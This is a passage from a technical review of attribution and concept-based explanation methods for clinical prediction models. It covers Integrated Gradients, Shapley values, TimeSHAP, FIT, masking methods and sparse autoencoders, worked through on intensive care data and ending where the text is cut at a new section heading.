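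Attention weights fail several of these axioms. The daily weights of Kaji and colleagues violate the dummy axiom, since a variable that the network ignores still receives a full share. Brunner and colleagues proved that many sets of attention weights can give the same output, so the weights are not implementation invariant either. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that the same axiom rules out DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass a prediction backwards through the network layer by layer. Completeness makes the size and sign of an attribution meaningful, because an attribution of +0.3 then accounts for 0.3 points of the difference in score.

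### Gradients and Integrated Gradients

The plain gradient is the simplest measure of response. In the example, ∂f/∂x₁ = x₂ = 1 and ∂f/∂x₂ = x₁ = 1. A common variant that Jin and colleagues describe multiplies each gradient by the input's value, which again gives 1 and 1. These values sum to 2, although the score is 1.

Gradients do worse when the response levels off. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets no attribution, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A risk model could respond to lactate in the same way. Once lactate was high enough, a little more would make no difference, so the reading that raised the score would get no attribution.

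Integrated Gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from the baseline input x′ to the patient x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the patient. If the baseline in the example is (0, 0), the point on the line at α is (α, α). The gradient for lactate there is α, which averages 0.5 over the line. Multiplying this average by the change in lactate, 1 − 0, gives an attribution of 0.5. Pressure also gets 0.5, and the two add up to f(1, 1) − f(0, 0) = 1, as completeness requires.

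A computer approximates the integral with a sum over small steps. With 20 steps, Sundararajan and colleagues' formula gives 0.525 for each input, a total of 1.05. They recommend checking the total against the true difference and adding steps if the two don't match. They found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for an LSTM that translated text, because its response was highly nonlinear. Recurrent models of long hospital stays may also need more steps.

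The straight line is only one possible path. If lactate rises first and the pressure drops afterwards, the path runs from (0, 0) through (1, 0) to (1, 1), and the whole score goes to pressure. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that among methods that use a single path, only the straight line always satisfies symmetry. However, *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) notes that the other axioms also allow averages over several paths, and that some of these averages satisfy symmetry too, so the axioms rule out some methods but leave more than one.

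### Shapley values, KernelSHAP and TimeSHAP

Shapley values are one such average, taken over every order in which the inputs can switch from baseline to actual values:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

M is the number of inputs, S runs over every set of inputs that leaves out i, and f(S) is the output when the inputs in S have the patient's values and the rest are absent. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. In the example, with absent inputs set to 0, switching the first input to the patient's value doesn't change the output, and switching the second adds 1 to it. Each input comes second in half the orders, so each gets 0.5.

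Integrated Gradients gives the same answer as Shapley values here, but the two methods can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues consider f = min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value everywhere on the straight line between the baseline and the input. Shapley values give 0.5 to each variable, because the output stays at 0 until both have switched from their baseline values to their input values. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is somewhat subjective.

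Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, made a stronger claim for Shapley values. They considered all explanations that assign one number to each input and add the numbers up. Only Shapley values, they showed, satisfy three properties together:

- **Local accuracy:** the numbers add up to the model's output, counting from the output with every input absent.
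- **Missingness:** an absent input gets zero.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that an input contributes more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall.

The proof starts after someone has decided what the model should receive in place of an absent input, so it cannot settle that decision.

Exact computation is impossible for most patient records. A stay in the MIMIC-III benchmark has 816 inputs (17 variables over 48 hours), and the number of possible sets has 246 digits. Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of sets and fits a linear formula g = φ₀ + Σφᵢzᵢ to the results, where zᵢ is 1 if input i is present and 0 if not. A set with k inputs present gets the weight

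π = (M − 1) / [C(M, k) × k × (M − k)]

where C(M, k) is the number of sets of that size. With four inputs, a set of one or three gets a weight of 0.25 and a set of two gets 0.125. The empty set and the full set get infinite weight, so the formula has to match them exactly. In the example this forces φ₀ = 0 and φ₁ + φ₂ = 1. The only other sets are lactate alone and pressure alone, and the model returns 0 for both. The values that come closest to these two zeros while adding up to 1 are 0.5 and 0.5, which are the Shapley values.

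KernelSHAP usually assumes that inputs are independent when it fills in absent ones. Inputs in hospital data are rarely independent, so many of the sampled records contain combinations of values that no patient would have. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that a model's response to such unfamiliar combinations could distort the attributions.

Bento and colleagues explain that KernelSHAP, as usually applied to a recurrent network, alters only the current input and leaves the hidden state unchanged. The attributions therefore cover only the latest event, even if the prediction depends mostly on earlier ones. Bento and colleagues cite earlier work on deaths in intensive care whose explanations had this limitation.

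TimeSHAP treats the whole sequence as a table of variables and events and replaces parts of it with averages from the training data. Replacing an event shows how much that event mattered to the prediction, and replacing a variable throughout shows how much that variable mattered. The method can also score single cells, but only where an important event meets an important variable. It groups the remaining cells together.

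Even a record of 48 events has about 281 trillion subsets, so TimeSHAP first merges the oldest events. It splits the record into an older and a newer part, computes Shapley values for the two parts from just four model runs, and moves the split back in time until the older part's attribution falls below a threshold. Bento and colleagues tested TimeSHAP on a bank's fraud model and were able to cut the sequences behind fraud alerts to 10% of their length. A medical history may not be as easy to shorten, since a diagnosis from years ago can still matter. The threshold also applies to the older events' combined attribution, so a harmful event and a protective one could cancel out and both be missed.

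*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) adapts TimeSHAP to intensive care records with irregular measurements. Unlike the original, its version explains the prediction at every time step, not just the final one, using only the record up to that step.

### Occlusion

Occlusion replaces one input at a time and records the change in the output:

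aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ replaced by xᵢ′)

Jin and colleagues trace this idea to work from 2008 and 2009, before deep learning became common. In the example, setting either lactate or the pressure drop to 0 lowers the score from 1 to 0, so occlusion gives each input an attribution of 1. The total of 2 violates completeness because occlusion counts the interaction between lactate and pressure twice.

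Each occlusion attribution of 1 is still correct, because it is the amount the model's score would fall if that one value, such as this patient's lactate, were normal. The attributions of 0.5 are harder to interpret, since resetting either value to normal lowers the score by 1. Occlusion therefore gives the easiest result to interpret when testing a claim about the model.

Removing one input at a time fails badly when inputs carry the same information. Suppose that f = max(x₁, x₂), where x₁ is 1 if noradrenaline was ordered and x₂ is 1 if a nurse noted the infusion. When both are 1, setting either to 0 leaves the score at 1, so both get an attribution of 0, although the score depends only on them. Shapley values give each of them 0.5.

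### Scoring a reading by the shift it causes

The methods so far were not designed for predictions that change as a stay goes on. Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, start from a model that updates its prediction at every step. Their method, FIT (Feature Importance in Time), scores a set of new readings S at time t by how much of the latest update it accounts for:

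I(S, t) = KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁)) − KL(p(y | X₀:ₜ) ‖ p(y | X₀:ₜ₋₁, x_S,ₜ))

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are the same. The first term is the total shift in the prediction since the previous step. The second term is the shift that remains unexplained when the model receives only the readings in S from the new step. The model still needs values for the other new readings, so a second network, trained on patient records, generates plausible ones from the patient's history and the readings in S.

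FIT compares probabilities, so let the risk in the example be 0.1 + 0.3x₁x₂. An hour ago both values were normal and the risk was 10%. Both have now changed and the risk is 40%, a shift of 0.31. If the generator predicts normal pressure whatever the lactate, lactate alone leaves the risk at 10%, the whole shift remains unexplained, and lactate scores 0. If the generator has instead learned that the two usually change together, and predicts an average pressure drop of 0.5, lactate alone gives a risk of 25%, the unexplained shift is 0.05, and lactate scores 0.26. FIT is explaining the same model in both cases, so its scores partly reflect how measurements vary together in patients, as do the Shapley values that follow the data.

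Scoring the two readings as a pair gives the full 0.31 with either generator. Tonekaboni and colleagues consider the ability to score readings together important for medicine, where a combination of changes in heart rate and blood pressure can signal instability. A high FIT score does not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, because the divergence measures only the size of the shift. FIT also counts only the shift at the step when a reading arrives, and Tonekaboni and colleagues leave delayed effects to future work.

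### Learning which readings the prediction needs

Another approach is to search for a small part of the record that is enough to reproduce the prediction. In *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) introduced Dynamask, which learns a mask with one number m between 0 and 1 for every variable at every time. In one version, the model receives

m·x + (1 − m)·μ

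where μ is the average of the same variable over nearby times. A mask value of 1 keeps the reading and 0 replaces it with the average. Another version blurs each reading into its neighbours, with more blur for lower values of m. An optimiser then adjusts the mask to minimise

error + λₐ × (area penalty) + λ_c × Σ |mₜ₊₁,ᵢ − mₜ,ᵢ|

The error is the change in the prediction. The area penalty pushes a chosen fraction of the mask towards 1 and the rest towards 0. Crabbé and van der Schaar look for the smallest fraction that keeps the error below a set limit.

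The last term is a smoothness penalty, which discourages jumps in the mask over time by adding up their sizes. A mask that keeps hours 18 to 22 jumps up once and down once, so its sum is 2. A mask that keeps only hours 18, 20 and 22 has a sum of 6. Crabbé and van der Schaar present the penalty as optional, for users who expect or prefer the important hours to be connected. When an explanation made with it marks five consecutive hours as important, some of that continuity may come from the penalty rather than the model.

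The meaning of a mask value depends on the replacement. If μ is 0 for both inputs in the example, the model receives m₁ and m₂ and returns m₁m₂, so the mask must keep both near 1 to preserve the score. If μ is instead the average of earlier values, and the pressure has been equally low for many hours, then μ for pressure is also 1. The mask can then drop the pressure reading without changing the score, and only lactate appears important. *Multimodal Interpretable Data-Driven Models for Early Prediction of Antimicrobial Multidrug Resistance* (2024) uses Dynamask with averages of earlier values. It interprets a low mask value to mean that an average of past readings could replace the current one, which is a narrower claim than that the variable did not matter.

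Enguehard (2023), in *Learning Perturbations to Explain Time Series Predictions*, objects that nearby averages are a poor replacement when a signal has long-range patterns. In a signal with regular spikes, averaging one spike away changes the input a great deal, and the spike may look important only for that reason. Enguehard's method, ExtremalMask, trains a small recurrent network NN(x) to produce the replacements while it learns the mask:

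minimise λ₁‖m‖₁ + λ₂‖NN(x)‖₁ + L(f(x), f(m·x + (1 − m)·NN(x)))

Here ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values and L is the change in the prediction. Without the second term, the network could copy the patient's record and the mask could drop everything. The second term pulls the replacements towards 0, but copying remains possible. With equal penalties, which Enguehard uses, keeping both readings in the example incurs the same total penalty as dropping both and having the network reproduce them.

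ExtremalMask has no smoothness penalty. Enguehard acknowledges that such masks, like FIT, do not show whether a reading raised or lowered the risk, and writes that fixing this would be very useful in healthcare.

### What an absent measurement means

All these methods except the plain gradient compare the patient with a substitute, and the choice of substitute can change the result completely. In every row of the table, the patient is at (1, 1), the model is f = x₁x₂, and Integrated Gradients and Shapley values agree.

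| What replaces the readings | Baseline | Score at baseline | Integrated Gradients and Shapley: lactate, pressure | Occlusion: lactate, pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal values | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| Averages over other patients | (0.2, 0.4) | 0.08 | 0.56, 0.36 | 0.8, 0.6 |
| The patient yesterday, with pressure already low | (0, 1) | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| The patient's last readings, both unchanged | (1, 1) | 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

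Low pressure accounts for half the score in the first row and none of it in the third, although the patient and the model are the same. Both results satisfy completeness and are true of the model. They differ because the first row compares the patient with a healthy person, while the third compares the patient today with the same patient yesterday.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline input that carries no signal and that the model scores near zero, such as a black image. Clinical data have no obvious equivalent, because measurements such as blood pressure are never absent in a living patient. On standardised MIMIC-III data, where zero is the population average, Enguehard found that replacing values with zero did almost as well in tests of faithfulness as using learned replacements, and better than using averages over time, as Dynamask does. Enguehard suggests that the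 averages did worse because many measurements vary little within a stay, so replacing a value with the patient's own average removes little information.

The population average is also a problematic baseline, because it may not match any real patient. Suppose half the patients are at (0, 0) and half at (1, 1). The average patient is at (0.5, 0.5) and scores 0.25, but the average of the patients' scores is 0.5. A method that inserts average values, as TimeSHAP does, would therefore start from a different baseline score than one that averages over real patients.

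A measurement can also be absent because staff never took it. If a researcher replaces a pH of 7.27 with 7.40 but leaves on the flag that marks it as measured, the experiment captures the model's response to the result. Turning off the flag too would add the model's response to someone having ordered the pH test.

### The patient's own earlier state

Comparing a patient with their own past is useful to a clinician who wants to know why an alert has fired now. Hardt, Rajkomar and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining an increase in predicted risk for clinical alerts*, developed a form of Integrated Gradients that makes this comparison. Its baseline is the patient's record up to the clinician's last visit. After the visit, the baseline keeps the time of each new measurement but replaces the result with the last value of that measurement from before the visit.

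They illustrate this with temperatures of 99, 100.1, 100.2 and 100.9°F, taken hourly from noon. To explain a rise in predicted risk between 1:30 and 3 pm, the method uses a baseline that repeats the 1 pm reading at 2 and 3 pm, giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1°F. It then averages gradients between the baseline and the actual sequence. Averaging matters because, if a patient's temperature rises from 98°F to 102°F, the predicted risk may be insensitive to small changes at 102°F but very sensitive near the fever threshold of 100.4°F.

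Because the baseline keeps the timing of all measurements, the method assigns no attribution to the fact that staff ordered a test. The attributions add up to the current risk minus the risk the model would have predicted if every new test had repeated the old result. This difference can be smaller than the full rise in risk since the last visit, because more frequent testing can itself raise the predicted risk.

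Hardt and colleagues trained an LSTM on MIMIC-III to predict death in hospital. They simulated alerts for patients whose predicted risk had risen by at least half, to 20% or more, between 12 and 24 hours after admission. An intensive care doctor and two medical students reviewed 40 alerts and judged whether the three top-ranked results from each method showed that the patient was deteriorating. The second task was detecting kidney injury, which the researchers defined by creatinine and urine output, so they knew which inputs should appear in a correct explanation.

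| Method | Mortality alerts: top three results judged relevant | Kidney injury: top result correct |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, patient's earlier values as baseline | 57% | 55% |
| Odds ratios for recent values | 52% | 53% |
| Attention weights | 33% | 30% |
| Plain gradients | 31% | 52% |
| Random choice | 24% | 10% |

On the mortality alerts, the 95% intervals for the top two methods overlap heavily (47% to 68% and 42% to 62%), so the advantage over a simple statistic is uncertain. A separate model generated the alerts, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful to that model. The ratings therefore measure plausibility, meaning whether the selected results looked relevant to clinicians.

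One case shows the effect of the baseline. The predicted risk for a patient with presumed sepsis rose from 62.3% to 86.2%. A version of the odds ratio method highlighted a temperature of 102.8°F, low urine output and an oxygen level of 100%, but all three were either already abnormal or unchanged. Integrated Gradients highlighted low urine output, a diastolic pressure of 55 mmHg and a mean pressure of 74 mmHg. Neither pressure was low enough on its own to require emergency action, but the diastolic pressure had been 72 and the mean pressure 95 for hours. The reviewers accepted all three Integrated Gradients findings as signs of deterioration.

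A change from the patient's own baseline can still reflect care as well as disease. Hardt and colleagues excluded drugs from the explanations because noradrenaline, for example, accompanies a high risk of death without causing it. A normal breath volume of 500 ml was also associated with high risk, because staff record this measurement only for patients on ventilators and tend to choose that setting for the more serious cases.

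### A stretch of signal has no "off" state

Replacing part of a continuous signal, such as an electrocardiogram (ECG), is harder than replacing a laboratory value. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) argues that a stretch of signal has no standard "off" state, and that the flat line, noise or average used to replace it often dominates the explanation. The method divides a heartbeat into the regions cardiologists name, such as the QRS complex (the sharp spike when the main chambers contract), and describes each region by features such as height and width. To simulate a region's absence, it draws these features from a reference group and generates a new curve that fits the rest of the beat. It then divides the model's log-odds among the regions using a two-level form of Shapley values.

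The same calculation also gives attributions for age and sex, which a heat map drawn over the ECG alone would leave out. In a model that detects thickening of the heart's main pumping chamber, age had a larger average attribution (1.66) than the QRS complex (1.43), the part of the ECG that cardiologists mainly use for this diagnosis.

The generated curves are only approximately realistic. When Menadjiev and colleagues checked whether real values fell within the generator's predicted ranges as often as they should, they found clear miscalibration. They have not yet studied whether the explanations help clinicians.

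The reference group also has to be chosen. By default, GRAIL uses people with normal results, so an attribution measures a departure from normal. With a group that has a competing diagnosis, the same calculation explains why the model chose one diagnosis over the other. Menadjiev and colleagues found that changing the reference barely affected their faithfulness scores, and they treat the choice as a decision about what the explanation means. A clinician therefore cannot use a faithfulness test to decide which comparison to use. The choice depends on whether the clinician wants to know why this patient differs from a healthy person, from other patients or from the same patient yesterday.

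## The view that explanations should be stated in clinical concepts

Menadjiev and colleagues divided a heartbeat into the regions that cardiologists name, which gave clinicians attributions for familiar units. Other researchers want the same for whole patient records. For the invented patient at hour 21, an attribution method would return separate scores for a systolic pressure of 85, a heart rate of 124, a pH of 7.27 and an order for noradrenaline. An intensive care doctor would interpret these four details together as shock.

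In *Self-explaining Neural Network with Concept-based Explanations for ICU Mortality Prediction*, Kumar, Yu and colleagues (2021) argue that clinicians use intermediate concepts of this kind to make decisions. They consider organ failure a more natural explanation of a death than a list of highly weighted variables.

Lists of variables can also be hard to use. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) computed attributions for a recurrent network that predicts kidney injury from 70,770 inputs. When averaged over patients, the occlusion attributions ranked an entry for a warming blanket first, followed by two entries about nitric oxide, an inhaled gas. The ranking by plain gradients shared little with this one except blood tests of kidney function, which are closely tied to the definition of the outcome. Mincu and colleagues caution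 that nobody has studied in depth how these methods behave on such sparse inputs, so the odd rankings may come from the methods as much as from the model.

Some researchers respond by building concepts or simple structure into a model before training it, while others look for concepts inside an existing model.

### Building concepts into the model

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) opposes explaining black boxes, meaning models that people cannot follow, at all when much depends on the decision. Rudin expects such explanations to perpetuate bad practice and possibly cause catastrophic harm, and wants developers to design models that people can interpret from the start. A model simple enough to read doesn't need a separate explanation, which could be unfaithful to it. Supporters often cite a pneumonia model that was readable enough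 for doctors to notice that it counted asthma as protective.

The main dispute is about accuracy. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that it is unclear whether high-stakes decisions ever require a black box, and that most people never try to build an interpretable alternative. In the heart failure study by Choi and colleagues, the logistic regression model received less information than RETAIN, so the study does not settle the dispute for patient records.

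Kumar and colleagues chose a compromise. They kept a recurrent network but made its prediction pass through six concepts, the organ scores of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA). Clinicians use SOFA to rate the lungs, circulation, liver, blood clotting, kidneys and nervous system from 0 (normal) to 4 (severe failure). An LSTM reads the record, and one set of layers predicts sⱼ, the worst score that organ system j will reach in the next 24 hours, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Another set computes a relevance rⱼ, also between 0 and 1. The predicted risk of death within 24 hours is then

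risk = sigmoid(Σⱼ rⱼsⱼ)

During training, the network learns to predict the organ scores as well as deaths, so anyone can check each sⱼ against what later happened to that organ. On 22,944 stays from MIMIC-IV, the model had an AUROC of 0.923, compared with 0.909 for the same network without the concept layers. The difference was not statistically significant, so adding the concept layers did not measurably worsen the predictions.

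In the published formula, however, neither rⱼ nor sⱼ can be negative and there is no constant term, so a patient with six healthy organ systems would get sigmoid(0), a 50% risk of death. Such a formula can still rank patients well enough for a high AUROC, but it cannot produce realistic risks.

The relevance scores are also hard to interpret, because the network computes them from its full hidden state. If the network predicted death because of a patient's cancer, it could raise the relevance of a mildly failing kidney, and the display would then show the kidney as the reason. The relevance scores show only how the final step combined the organ scores, although Kumar and colleagues write that they give insight into why a patient died.

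Raghu, Guttag and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Predict with Supporting Evidence*, tied their concepts to physiology. Their model does not read a full record. It takes an electrocardiogram and a few recent measurements from a patient who is about to have a heart catheter and predicts death within six months. It also estimates five quantities, including cardiac output (the blood the heart pumps per minute) and the resistance of the blood vessels. A standard equation for blood flow links the estimates to blood pressure:

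C·dP/dt + P/R = I(t)

P is the pressure, I is the flow from the heart, R is the resistance and C measures how easily the arteries stretch. Training favours estimates that reproduce the patient's measured pressures and heart rate.

With 3,728 patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.74, and a similar network without the concepts had 0.75. About 80% of the patients had a measured cardiac output, and for them the estimates separated low from normal output fairly well (an F1 of 0.78, where 1 is perfect). Too few patients had measurements of the other quantities to check those estimates directly, so Raghu and colleagues instead showed that the estimates reproduced systolic pressure with a median error of 1.6 mmHg. This is weaker evidence that the estimates are correct, because many combinations of five unknown quantities can reproduce two pressures and a heart rate.

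Patients at high predicted risk had lower cardiac output and higher resistance, as cardiologists would expect. But the method itself produces part of this agreement, because the researchers had estimated typical values separately for patients who died and patients who survived, and training pulls each patient's estimates towards the typical values for the group that matches the predicted risk. Raghu and colleagues call the concepts "supporting evidence" instead of an explanation, since nothing guarantees a causal link between the concepts and the prediction.

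### Finding a concept's direction in a finished model

A hospital may not want to retrain a model it already has. To test whether such a model uses a concept, Mincu and colleagues adapted concept activation vectors, which other researchers had developed for image models. The method relies on the idea that the model's hidden states for patients to whom a concept such as infection applies may differ from those for other patients in a consistent direction.

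To find the direction, they select patients with the concept and controls matched on features such as age, length of stay and death in hospital. They choose a time window, such as the 24 hours before a kidney injury, and record the network's hidden states within it. They fit a linear classifier to these states to tell the two groups apart. Its coefficients, scaled to length 1, form the concept vector v. They count the concept as encoded only if the classifier does better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

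Two scores then follow a patient over time:

presence = (hₜ − hₜ₋₂₄)·v / ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₂₄‖

influence = ∇f(hₜ)·v

Here hₜ is the hidden state at hour t and f is the part of the network that turns it into a risk. Presence runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether the hidden state has moved in the concept's direction over the past 24 hours. Influence is the rate at which the risk changes if the hidden state moves slightly further in that direction.

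Presence and influence can differ sharply. Suppose the concept's direction is v = (0.6, 0.8) and the hidden state has changed by (1, 2) since yesterday. Presence is 2.2/2.24 = 0.98, so the state has moved almost exactly in the concept's direction. If the gradient is (0.10, −0.05), influence is only 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.02, so the concept hardly affects the model's prediction at that hour.

Mincu and colleagues first tried the method on artificial data with two concepts, each determining one of two outcomes. The presence score rose when a concept appeared, and only the correct concept influenced each outcome. They then applied the method to the kidney injury model, which they had trained on MIMIC-III. The model had an AUROC of 0.798.

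| Concept | Result |
|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself, as a check | Clearly encoded, with a positive influence on the predicted risk |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | Encoded, but with a small influence and similar presence scores in controls just before the injury |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Encoded (classifier accuracy 61% to 65%), with an influence on the predicted risk |
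| Sex, which was not an input | No classifier did significantly better than chance |

With an accuracy of 61% to 65%, the antibiotics vector separates the groups only loosely. Patients on antibiotics differ from other patients in more ways than infection, and Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that an overlooked confounder could produce a significant vector. The result for sex does not rule out that the model uses it, since the researchers may have chosen the wrong time window or too varied a group of patients. They also warn of confirmation bias, because a user could keep adjusting the groups and windows until the expected concept appeared.

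### Learning a dictionary of concepts

Concept vectors can find only concepts that someone has defined. Reading the hidden state directly is also difficult because each of its numbers typically mixes unrelated clinical concepts, as *Glyph* (2026) explains. A sparse autoencoder addresses both problems by learning a large dictionary and approximating each hidden state as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Using only a few entries at a time encourages each one to have a distinct meaning.

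Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, designed a sparse autoencoder for intensive care records. Ordinary sparse autoencoders often learn very local features, while a clinical episode lasts for hours and involves several variables. Each of the 1,280 entries in their dictionary therefore has up to four time windows, or "islands", and a short list of variables. The predictive model stays frozen, and the autoencoder works in five steps.

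1. It places the model's hidden states in a grid, so that H[t,v] is the hidden state for variable v at hour t.
2. Each entry k reads up to five variables and computes an activation for every hour, aₖ(t) = ReLU(Σᵥ wₖᵥ(H[t,v]·dₖ) + bₖ). The weights wₖᵥ pick the variables, dₖ is a learned direction, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0.
3. A small network gives each window a centre μ, and the spread of the activations around it sets a width σ. The window's weight at hour t is exp(−(t − μ)²/2σ²).
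4. The autoencoder keeps 128 of the 5,120 possible windows for each stay, mainly those with the strongest activation, and suppresses activations outside them.
5. It rebuilds the grid as Σₖ âₖ(t)wₖᵥpₖ plus a constant. Here âₖ is the activation that remains, pₖ is the entry's learned contribution to the hidden state, and each entry may now use only three variables.

A kidney entry might combine creatinine, urea and urine output, using a window centred on hour 24 with a width of 3 hours. The window's weight would be 1 at hour 24, 0.61 at hour 27 and 0.01 at hour 33.

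Training compares the rebuilt grid with the original and does not use patients' outcomes. The dictionary therefore describes what the model represents, which may include much that does not affect a given prediction. A second small network, the selector, scores the windows for each patient. Yeo and colleagues train it so that the selected windows alone reproduce the model's output and removing them weakens the prediction.

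### How well the dictionary describes the models

Yeo and colleagues tested the method on five models: a transformer that sorts measurements into bins, the same transformer with pretraining, and three published designs called STraTS, HyMaTE and BAT. The data covered the first 48 hours of 28,626 stays from MIMIC-III and 46,140 from MIMIC-IV. The models predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days and stays of more than a week.

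To measure faithfulness, the researchers altered the top-ranked 5% to 50% of readings and averaged the change in the prediction. A larger change indicates a more faithful explanation. They altered readings in three ways: replacing each with the patient's value of the same variable nearest in time, deleting it, or replacing it with the median for all patients. Each cell gives the score for the concept dictionary, followed by the best score of any competing method.

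| Model | Nearest value | Deletion | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | **0.086**, 0.063 | **0.197**, 0.191 | 0.092, **0.100** |
| Pretrained transformer | **0.076**, 0.054 | **0.071**, 0.069 | 0.071, **0.086** |
| HyMaTE | **0.097**, 0.062 | 0.118, **0.143** | **0.099**, 0.098 |
| BAT | **0.043**, 0.037 | 0.074, **0.100** | 0.038, **0.071** |
| STraTS | 0.016, **0.071** | 0.067, **0.252** | 0.015, **0.106** |

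The main result, that the dictionary gives the most faithful explanations on four of five models, holds only for the nearest-value test, which Yeo and colleagues prefer as the most realistic. The dictionary scores best on two models with deletion and on one with medians. It scores poorly on STraTS because that model repeatedly averages its hidden states, which blurs the differences between variables. When the researchers replaced the averaging with a more common design, the nearest-value score for deaths in MIMIC-III rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the best competitor's 0.050.

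Further tests on the first transformer's predictions of death show how much of the tidy structure comes from the autoencoder's design. Removing the time windows hardly changed faithfulness (0.145, down from 0.149). Removing a training penalty that pushes each entry towards variables from one organ system raised faithfulness to 0.184, but reduced the share of entries with at least two variables from the same system from 91.9% to 36.9%. A concept that looks like pure kidney failure may therefore look that way because of the penalty, much as a Dynamask explanation can be continuous because of its smoothness term.

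The entries have some effect on predictions. Removing the 26 that the selector ranked highest shifted the predicted risk by 0.170 on average, while removing 26 selected entries in random order shifted it by 0.099. The dictionary also worked without retraining on later MIMIC-IV patients, although they came from the same hospital. Faithfulness fell only from 0.149 to 0.130.

It is less clear whether an entry describes the model or the patients. When Yeo and colleagues matched the first transformer's entries with those of the other four models, 78% to 88% of pairs shared at least two of their three main variables. But how strongly one entry responded to a patient correlated only weakly with how strongly its match did (0.11 to 0.25). They infer that the groups of variables come largely from the data and that each model uses them differently. Retraining the dictionary and selector on one model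 gave a similar overlap in variables (77%) and a higher correlation (0.41).

In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) report less reproducible features. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on a small transformer for coded patient histories, and only 21% of the features recurred when they changed the random seed. This figure is not directly comparable with the 77% because the two teams matched features by different criteria. Sainsbury and colleagues advise against treating individual features as robust biomarkers.

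They also found that the features can leave out a substantial part of what the model has learned. A simple classifier using the first 48 hours of MIMIC-IV stays predicted death with an AUROC of 0.914 from the original hidden states and 0.836 from the sparse features. Simple counts of the events in the record did better than the features, at 0.864. On a second intensive care database, using the features instead of the hidden states lowered the AUROC by only 0.009. How much the features omit therefore has to be measured for each model and dataset.

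### Labels and written explanations

The dictionary gives variables, times and example patients for each entry, but no name. Yeo and colleagues had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write a label and a description for each commonly used entry. Four experienced clinicians then rated 30 labels from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, although they often disagreed about individual labels. Some low-rated labels were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" for variables that could not distinguish between types of shock.

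The clinicians judged whether a label fitted the variables and example patients, so their ratings do not show that the predictive model uses the concept. Some concepts with sensible labels also include odd variables. The concept for severe acidosis includes a type of insulin, perhaps because patients with diabetes often appear among the examples. The concept for stable circulation gives weight to a heart failure test that none of the example patients had.

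The researchers also compared two written explanations for each of 50 predictions. The language model wrote one from the five highest-ranked concepts and the other from the 75 readings that Integrated Gradients ranked highest. It also received all of the patient's measurements both times. The table shows the majority vote of the same four clinicians.

| Question | Concepts better | Integrated Gradients better | Tie |
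|---|---|---|---|
| Which text better identifies clinical concepts? | 39 | 4 | 7 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do next? | 23 | 9 | 18 |
| Which conveys its source analysis more faithfully? | 4 | 4 | 42 |

The first question favours a method that supplies named concepts, and the clinicians' agreement on individual cases was close to chance. The third question tests whether the text matches the concepts or attributions given to the language model, but not whether those describe the predictive model.

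Most of the advantage came from the labels. With GPT-4o, a second language model, as the judge, the concept-based texts had won the first question by 33 to 15. When the researchers removed the labels and descriptions but kept the variables, times and weights, the result was 24 to 23. Yeo and colleagues point out that the labels draw on examples from many patients, which only a shared dictionary can supply. But when the language model grouped each patient's Integrated Gradients readings into concepts before writing, its texts beat those based on the labelled dictionary by 39 to 11. They warn that a language model with strong clinical knowledge can write a fluent explanation from any source, so a well-written text may not reflect the predictive model's reasoning.

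## The view that predictions should be validated and explanations are not evidence

Yeo and colleagues warned that a language model can write a fluent explanation from any source. Sceptics have a similar worry about explanations of clinical models in general. They accept hospitals using sequence models, but argue that a hospital should decide whether to trust a model by measuring how well it predicts and whether patients do better when clinicians use it. In their view, an explanation of one prediction adds little to those measurements and may mislead its reader.

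### A highlight does not show why a reading mattered

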